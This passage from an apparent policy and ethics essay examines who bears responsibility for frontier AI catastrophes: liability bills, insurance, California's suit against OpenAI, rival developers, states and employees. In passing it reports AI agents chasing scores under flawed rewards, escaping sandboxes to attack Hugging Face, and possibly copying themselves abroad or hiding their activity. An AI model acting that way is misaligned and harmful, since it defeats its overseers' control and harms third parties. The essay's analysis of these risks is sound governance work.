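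Trout also prefers no-fault liability, because insurers sometimes help their customers argue their way out of blame. This seems to conflict with Shavell's finding that a negligence rule makes a company with limited assets more careful, but that finding matters most when the company has no insurance. Once the law requires insurance and an insurer checks the company's precautions, a negligence rule is less necessary, and no-fault liability compensates more victims.

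The plan has several limits. Insurance can reduce accidents, but terrorists can't insure their attacks, and Trout accepts that insurers will never replace the police. A developer might insure itself against claims that it carelessly helped a terrorist, but the insurer would have to predict what criminals will do with a new model. Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes to base premiums on. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in mandatory insurance, although it didn't fund the research.

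The most important limit on insurance is the size of the loss it can cover. Trout counts accidents above $100 million as catastrophic, and a mutual could probably cover many of these. But a $500 billion loss is 5,000 times that threshold, and a mutual of five AI companies has only those companies' money and whatever outside insurers will add. Mandatory insurance therefore seems most useful for serious accidents well short of the worst, where it could pay for inspections that might also reveal larger dangers.

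### Liability clauses in US bills

Shared liability and insurance both depend on someone being liable. If courts rarely hold developers responsible, their insurers and rivals face little risk of having to pay. Legislators have moved away from developer liability and then partly back to it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, several states' proposals focused more on transparency and less on liability.

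Some federal proposals would make developers easier to sue. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act's liability regime as ambitious because developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule would suit a case where an agent breaks into another company during a test. It might not apply when a criminal deliberately uses a model to build a weapon, because the user intended the harm. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the CLAIM Act, which Rep. Lori Trahan announced in October, would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

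Two other proposals come closer to settling who pays when the developer can't. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* describes the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. Victims could sue deployers, the businesses that use or offer an AI system, if those businesses misused or substantially modified it. A deployer could ask the court to drop it from the case if the developer was available, solvent and within the court's reach, so in cases of misuse or modification the deployer would be a kind of back-up payer.

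Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March 2026 would impose joint and several liability when a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026)). Under that rule, a victim can collect the whole amount from either company. This helps when the deployer can pay what the developer cannot, as when a small developer supplied a large bank. It helps much less when a frontier developer supplied a small business.

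In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a bill that would protect developers from many lawsuits if they disclosed how their systems work, and leave doctors, engineers and other professionals liable for errors in work they do with AI (The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*). A doctor can check a diagnosis, so the rule makes some sense for ordinary mistakes. But it would work poorly for catastrophes, because a professional could neither prevent them nor pay for the damage.

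None of these liability rules would give a developer more money to pay damages. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, calls liability the backstop that would give a developer's other obligations consequences. It criticizes the blueprint for stating liability only as a principle, without a workable standard. For catastrophes, a workable standard would have to specify who is at fault, how much money must be available, and who must provide it.

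### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used existing law to sue OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers or disturbs the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

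NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

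California Attorney General Rob Bonta has asked for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices and for the company to give up any profits from the risky ones, the Associated Press reports. The July attack injured nobody and exposed a limited amount of data, so compensation alone might cost OpenAI very little. Giving up profits could cost much more, because the amount depends on what the company gained rather than how much harm the attack caused. An order to change its practices could also directly prevent another accident, which makes the suit partly a form of oversight.

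But lawsuits are a slow way to oversee developers. Bonta filed the suit four months after the attack, and OpenAI's models will probably have changed several times before a judge decides what the company should have done. The state also depends heavily on OpenAI for the facts, which illustrates Shavell's worry that some harm never leads to a lawsuit. If the agents had hidden their activity better, Hugging Face might never have known whom to blame.

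### Harms too large for anyone to pay

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has suggested using smaller accidents to make developers pay for the risk of larger ones. Courts would add punitive damages when an accident showed that a company had risked a catastrophe too large to compensate. Suppose that for every $500 billion catastrophe there are 20 near misses with the same cause. A court could charge $25 billion for each near miss, which a developer with $50 billion can pay. If the chance of a near miss is 40% and safety work halves it, the work saves the developer an expected $5 billion, the same amount it saves society.

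This is a clever response to the judgment-proof problem, but it requires the court to know that there are 20 near misses for each catastrophe, rather than 2 or 2,000. It also gives a company that might owe $25 billion a powerful reason to hide a near miss. And some catastrophes may happen without a near miss first.

Liability also gives a developer no more reason to prevent a disaster that far exceeds its assets than one that just exhausts them. A developer with $50 billion might have to choose whether to halve a 2% chance of a $50 billion accident or a 2% chance of a $5 trillion one. Either precaution reduces its expected liability by $0.5 billion, so it will choose the cheaper one, although the second prevents a hundred times as much expected harm. Pooling the industry's money would only raise the level of damage at which this problem begins. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost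 the United States $16 trillion. Five developers that gave up $100 billion each would cover about 3% of that.

Compensation also requires someone to receive it. If a catastrophe killed a million people, courts could still award damages to their families. But nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone, so a developer's expected liability for it is zero.

A government could try to solve this by charging developers an annual fee in advance for the risk they create. Collecting the fee wouldn't depend on anyone surviving a disaster, and the expense might make dangerous projects less attractive. But officials would need to know the risk quite accurately, and a rich developer could pay the fee and carry on. Paying doesn't release a company from its duty not to impose an unacceptable risk of death on other people. For the worst harms, a developer has to show that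 its precautions are adequate before it runs the model, and someone must have the power to stop it if it can't.

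## Residual responsibility of other firms, states and individuals

Residual responsibility is the general duty to protect people that falls on everyone else when no assigned institution is carrying it out. Suppose a developer runs hacking agents in a sandbox its own engineers consider unsafe. CAISI has the legal power to stop the tests and knows about them but does nothing, and the law names no back-up. Goodin holds that the duty then returns to everyone. In this case, that includes rival developers, cloud providers, foreign governments, the developer's own staff and ordinary citizens. Any of them could reasonably ask why they should do more because somebody else did less.

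### The dispute over taking up the slack

Taking up the slack means doing more than one's own share because others haven't done theirs. In *Taking up the slack?*, Miller (2013) says the question of whether to do this arises when several agents can avert a harm by acting together, each knows its fair share, and some choose not to do it. One of his examples is ocean fishing, where national quotas would keep fish stocks stable if every country respected them.

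Philosophers usually argue about a simpler case. Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory* discusses Peter Singer's version, in which ten adults come across a pond where the same number of children are drowning. Any adult could save all ten children, but a fair division would give each adult one. If nine adults walk away, must the tenth save one child or all ten?

Liam Murphy's theory implies that the tenth adult needs to save only one child. He thinks the duty to help belongs to the whole group of people who could help, and that each member owes only a fair share of it. Otherwise conscientious people would have to do the shirkers' share as well. Miller reaches a similar conclusion because the other nine adults, unlike a fallen tree that blocks the path, are moral agents and so remain responsible for the children they abandoned. He still thinks the tenth adult has a humanitarian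 obligation to save the rest, but not a duty of justice that others could enforce. Murphy allows that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska object that Murphy has to fix everyone's share at a single moment and has no good way to choose that moment, since the adults might arrive at the pond twenty seconds apart. In another of their cases, one adult saves all ten children without any sacrifice. The other nine adults then have nobody left to save, so her action has shrunk their duties. It is hard to see why a duty can shrink when others do more but can't grow when they do less.

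Anja Karnein separates what the tenth adult owes the children from what the other nine owe her. Only the nine have treated her unfairly, so their unfairness doesn't justify her letting the children drown. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, similarly argues that a shirker wrongs both the people he fails to rescue and whoever has to do his part. He may therefore owe the tenth adult compensation, but she still has to keep rescuing children as long as the burden on her is reasonable.

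Stemplowska defends the duty to take up the slack only where people are in dire need. She doubts, for example, that a lecturer must mark the exams a lazy colleague has left. Her position seems the most plausible, and people threatened by a catastrophe are in dire need.

One practical objection to slack-taking is that it rewards shirkers. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worried that people would be tempted to do nothing if they knew that someone more conscientious would step in. In *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory*, Chahboun treats the problem as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Governments play this game too. After a shipwreck near Lampedusa killed more than 300 migrants in 2013, Italy ran a naval rescue programme that, according to Finley, saved some 200,000 people in a year. Italy then asked the rest of the European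 Union to share the cost. The EU's border agency replaced the programme with one that critics said put border control before rescue.

Even if Murphy is right, his theory does little to excuse AI companies, because it covers only duties to help, and a developer's duty to contain its own agents is a duty to avoid harm.

### Why other developers can't make up for a careless one

In the pond case, one rescuer can fully replace another. The same is true of donors to famine relief and, for the most part, of those who cut greenhouse gas emissions, but not of those who could reduce the risk from frontier models.

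Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Now suppose one of them, developer A, becomes careless and its risk rises to 10%. The table shows the total risk after various responses.

| Risk from A | Risk from each of the other four | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 1% | 13.5% |
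| 10% | 0.5% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 0% | 10.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 41.0% |

If the other four firms halve their own risk, perhaps at great expense, the total falls only from 13.5% to 11.8%. Even if they all shut down, it is still 10%. Persuading A to go halfway back to its old standard reduces the total by more than shutting down the other four, and persuading it to go all the way back restores the original 4.9%. The worst response is to copy A to keep up with it, which raises the total to 41%.

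The calculation assumes that careful developers can't block harm that A causes. That is roughly true of containment, since they don't control A's sandbox. But they can help hospitals fix software flaws or give investigators tools for finding escaped agents. If such work stopped half the catastrophes A would otherwise cause, A's effective risk would fall to 5%. So it makes sense for careful developers to compensate for A through defence and emergency response, but for containment somebody has to change what A does.

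*The Struggle for Climate Justice in a Non-Ideal World* (Caney, 2016) lists six ways to respond when others neglect their duties on climate change. All six have rough equivalents for AI.

| Response | Climate example | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Aim lower | Accept more warming | Accept a higher risk of catastrophe |
| Do the others' part | Cut one's own emissions further | Spend more on one's own safety |
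| Let third parties bear costs | Build a dam that displaces a village | Disconnect a data centre that innocent customers also use |
| Let victims impose costs on the shirkers | Allow poor countries steps that would otherwise be wrong | Let hospitals block all of A's services |
| Give up other ideals | Flood a place of great natural value | Keep more safety research secret |
| Change incentives so that others comply | End fossil fuel subsidies | Sell computing power only to developers that pass inspections |

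In an earlier article, Caney called duties of the last kind second-order responsibilities: duties to see that other agents carry out theirs. The five-developer example suggests that these matter most for AI. Caney adds that the right response varies between agents, and that more powerful agents generally have to do more. A company that rents computers to A therefore has a greater residual responsibility than a rival laboratory, because it can refuse to renew the contract. He also advises people to watch for moments when change is easier, such as when an old power station needs replacing. Similarly, a developer is easier to influence when it is raising money or negotiating for a new data centre.

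Second-order responsibility has limits. A rival that hacks into A's servers to stop a training run commits a crime and might cause the accident it fears. Companies also have an interest in calling their competitors dangerous. In June, an untested report from Amazon helped cause the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5. A company with evidence against A should give it to someone who can test it. If nobody will test it, the company should publish what it safely can.

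### What developers promise to do about careless rivals

Some developers' safety policies cover the case of a careless rival, mainly by letting the company relax its own precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework treats some precautions as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would achieve little unless every developer adopted them.

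Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar clause. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its contribution to the total risk would then be small. It would also have to acknowledge the danger publicly and urge the US government to regulate. In February 2026 the company replaced this policy with one that separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

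The claim that another firm contributes little to the harm is sometimes true of misuse. If a terrorist can already get instructions for a pathogen from A's model, another company that withholds them may not save many lives. The claim is not true of losing control of agents. When A's risk is already 10%, a second developer that goes from 1% to 10% raises the total risk across all developers from 13.5% to 21.4%. That increase of 7.9 percentage points is nearly as large as the 8.6 points that A's carelessness added, so A's conduct is a poor excuse for the second developer.

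### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI has since proposed the opposite kind of promise, under which companies would hold back together. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests basing shared safety standards partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower number means better prediction. On OpenAI's logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.

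Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to a limit that none will cross until they can monitor their models better. For example, they might agree not to train a model below 0.70 until they have a reliable replacement for reading its chain of thought.

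Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea on November 30. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises their two principles: developers should agree on limits, which can rise over time, to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. They say OpenAI's September pause in training had a "real competitive cost". They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and they think every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

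Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but argued that its measure, perplexity, misses much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning can then make the model far more capable without changing that score. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models, using a general capability index where higher is better.

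| Model | Pretraining score | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach agents to chase scores, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores from different companies are hard to compare because they depend on the training data and how each model divides up text.

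Kaplan would instead combine several measures, including capability benchmarks for finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants embedded outside auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally to build its successor. His figures also present a problem for legislators, because most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, the threshold in all three state laws.

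The two companies seem to disagree more about which measure to use than about whether one is needed. Kaplan is right that perplexity alone is too easy to get around, but a combination of measures that includes it might work. Enforcement is the larger gap. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI's post leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. If A can ignore a limit without consequence, the total risk in the example stays at 13.5%.

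A promise to hold back if others do is still worth making. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016) argue in *The Transfer of Duties* that when nobody can solve a problem alone, each person should signal that she will help create a group that can, provided the others will too. She must then follow through once she reasonably believes that they will. OpenAI has sent such a signal, and the next step would be for each developer to publish what limit it would accept, what evidence it would need that its rivals were complying, and which inspectors it would admit.

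Developers' recent conduct is mixed evidence of whether they would follow through. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. But The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies kept releasing more advanced models after calling for a slower pace. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for legislation to require risk assessments and independent testing. Such legislation would bind even developers that refuse to make commitments, provided they fall within its jurisdiction.

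### States that fail to control their developers

A developer may be out of reach because its own government refuses to act. In international law, the Responsibility to Protect addresses governments that fail to protect people. In 2001 a commission convened by Canada proposed that the rule against intervening in other countries should not apply when people are suffering serious harm and their state is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. United Nations members adopted a narrower version in 2005. It covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity, and applies when national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect their people. Only the Security Council can authorise force under it.

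Supporters of the responsibility to protect often call Kenya its best success. After the disputed election there in December 2007, more than 1,000 people died in the violence, and Kofi Annan brokered a power-sharing deal within weeks, without the use of force. The principle's record is poor where great powers disagree. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya. NATO's bombing helped rebels to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and years of conflict followed. Russia and China complained that NATO had exceeded its mandate, and they repeatedly vetoed resolutions on Syria, where hundreds of thousands of people died.

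The principle doesn't cover AI accidents. Even if it did, the Security Council would be unlikely to act, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and both countries have a veto. Some governments also use the words "unwilling or unable" to justify attacking armed groups inside another country, but that doctrine is much more disputed. Extending it to AI could give one nuclear power an excuse to bomb another's data centres.

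Distinguishing unable states from unwilling ones is still useful because, as with agencies, each failure needs a different remedy. An unable state needs engineers, testing tools and money from others, while an unwilling one needs pressure, such as losing access to foreign markets or chips. Inability seems to be common. The World Internet Conference examined how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks by August 2026, and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

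The duty to prevent cross-border harm is a better legal basis for AI because it applies to the state where the danger starts and doesn't require an invasion. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may allow such serious harm to another's territory, and ordered controls on the smelter. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines in its waters that had killed more than 40 British sailors. Nobody proved who had laid them, but the court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn approaching ships.

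A government that learned of an AI agent's escape from a local laboratory and told nobody would be in a similar position to Albania, which the International Court of Justice held responsible in 1949 for failing to warn ships of mines in its waters. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission said that states should also require prior authorisation for hazardous activities, assess their risks and notify countries that could be harmed. Its articles are not a treaty, and they cover only harm through "physical consequences", so they fit an engineered pathogen better than deleted bank records.

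This duty generally requires a state to take reasonable care, not to succeed in preventing harm. What counts as reasonable depends on the danger, so a country with frontier developers should at least know which of them are running dangerous tests. A purely voluntary testing scheme can't guarantee that it will know, so the American and British arrangements look inadequate even by this modest standard.

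Some proposals would turn the duty to warn into a routine by creating a channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other. In September 2024, scientists from China, North America and Europe, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Venice and called for agreements under which national AI safety authorities would report incidents and plan jointly for emergencies. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends that countries coordinate their reporting and respond jointly. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent during the Cold War when they established a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1971 to notify each other immediately of an unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

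If an American company's agents copied themselves to a data centre in Shanghai, CISA would need to tell a Chinese official which machines to isolate and which records to preserve. It could do this without revealing the model's weights. Getting someone to answer would be harder. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange test messages every week would probably answer more reliably than ministers who speak only in a crisis.

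Both countries might fear that reporting an accident would expose a weakness or invite blame. They could start by reporting incidents that threaten both, such as copies of an agent spreading through commercial servers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that in June OpenAI suggested an international body that could slow AI development. An incident channel is less ambitious and requires much less trust, so it could come first.

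### How citizens pass a duty to the state and get it back

Most people can't inspect a laboratory or call a foreign minister. Collins and Lawford-Smith explain what they can do instead with the example of a poor community of a hundred people. An earthquake leaves ten of them homeless. Tui, one of the other ninety, is too poor to help much by herself, but together the ninety could support the victims. To pass on her duty, she must take four steps:

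1. Do what she reasonably can to bring about a group capable of helping.
2. Want the group to help on her behalf.
3. Tell the group so.
4. Do what she reasonably can to reach a justified belief that the group will in fact help.

The group then has its own duty and gives its members roles, such as housing two victims or baking ten loaves of bread.

A voter in Ohio who worries about AI might meet her responsibility by supporting a candidate who wants a federal regulator, writing to her representative, and following the news to see whether the regulator does its job. If the government then fails, she has still done what she originally owed, but Collins and Lawford-Smith say that she acquires a new duty when she discovers the failure. She may then have to campaign for reform or support another organisation that can do some of the work. They mention a coup as a possibility in extreme cases, but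 nobody has to bear disproportionate costs, and the costs of overthrowing a government over AI policy would surely be disproportionate.

The fourth step is hard to take while the US government keeps its review framework and much of CAISI's work secret. A voter who can't tell whether anyone is testing the models has little reason to believe that the state is acting on her behalf, so she can't be confident that she has handed over her duty, even if the secret tests are excellent. Citizens should first press the government to publish this information, since they need it to judge everything else.

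People with a role inside an institution owe more. Collins and Lawford-Smith think that Kea, whose task after the earthquake is to bake bread, may also have to encourage other members or do their work when they fail. By the same reasoning, a CAISI tester whose superiors suppress her report has duties beyond writing it. She should object on the record and, if the law allows, take her objection to Congress.

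### Whether employees should speak up, resign or stay

A developer's employees may be the only people who know that a test is unsafe. They can usually raise the concern with a manager and then with the board, but this helps only if someone who listens has the power to stop the work. On the night before the *Challenger* launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that built the boosters warned about the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the seven astronauts aboard died. Boisjoly later gave evidence to the presidential commission.

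California's Senate Bill 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. But these protections cover only staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices an open internet connection has to rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. Legislators should extend the protections to everyone who works at a developer, including contractors.

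Several people have recently gone further and resigned. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that public attention to AI risk surged afterward. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On October 8 Bengio published an appeal called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

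An employee who leaves an AI developer deprives it of skilled work and, if they are a well-known safety researcher, of the reassurance their presence gives outsiders. Leaving can also free them to speak. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after he learned that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. His departure didn't delay the American bomb, but he later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control.

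The case for staying is that the most careful employees are the worst ones to lose. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, depriving it of its best critics. If the OpenAI employees who spotted the first warning signs before the Hugging Face attack had already resigned, perhaps nobody would have noticed those signs. People can also work for a developer while believing the danger is very large. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk.

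To compare these arguments, suppose that in the five-developer example A is careless, and an engineer at one of the other four companies keeps her employer's risk at 1%. Her likely replacement would let it rise to 1.2%, which would add about 0.17 percentage points to the total risk. If her public resignation led Congress to pass a law that made A careful again, the total would fall by 8.6 points. Resigning therefore reduces the expected risk if it has more than about a 2% chance of leading to the law. A famous researcher might have that much influence, but a junior engineer probably doesn't, and the twentieth resignation will attract less attention than the first.

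The comparison changes if she works for A and her managers ignore her. Collins and Lawford-Smith doubt that people have a duty to stay in a role they reasonably believe is pointless. A safety researcher can test whether her role is pointless by asking which decisions in the past year would have been different without her. If she can't name one, her work is mainly helping A look responsible.

People who stay may also get used to risks that would have shocked them when they joined. They can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make them leave, such as the company restarting a test before anyone has explained an escape, and giving a copy to a friend outside the company.
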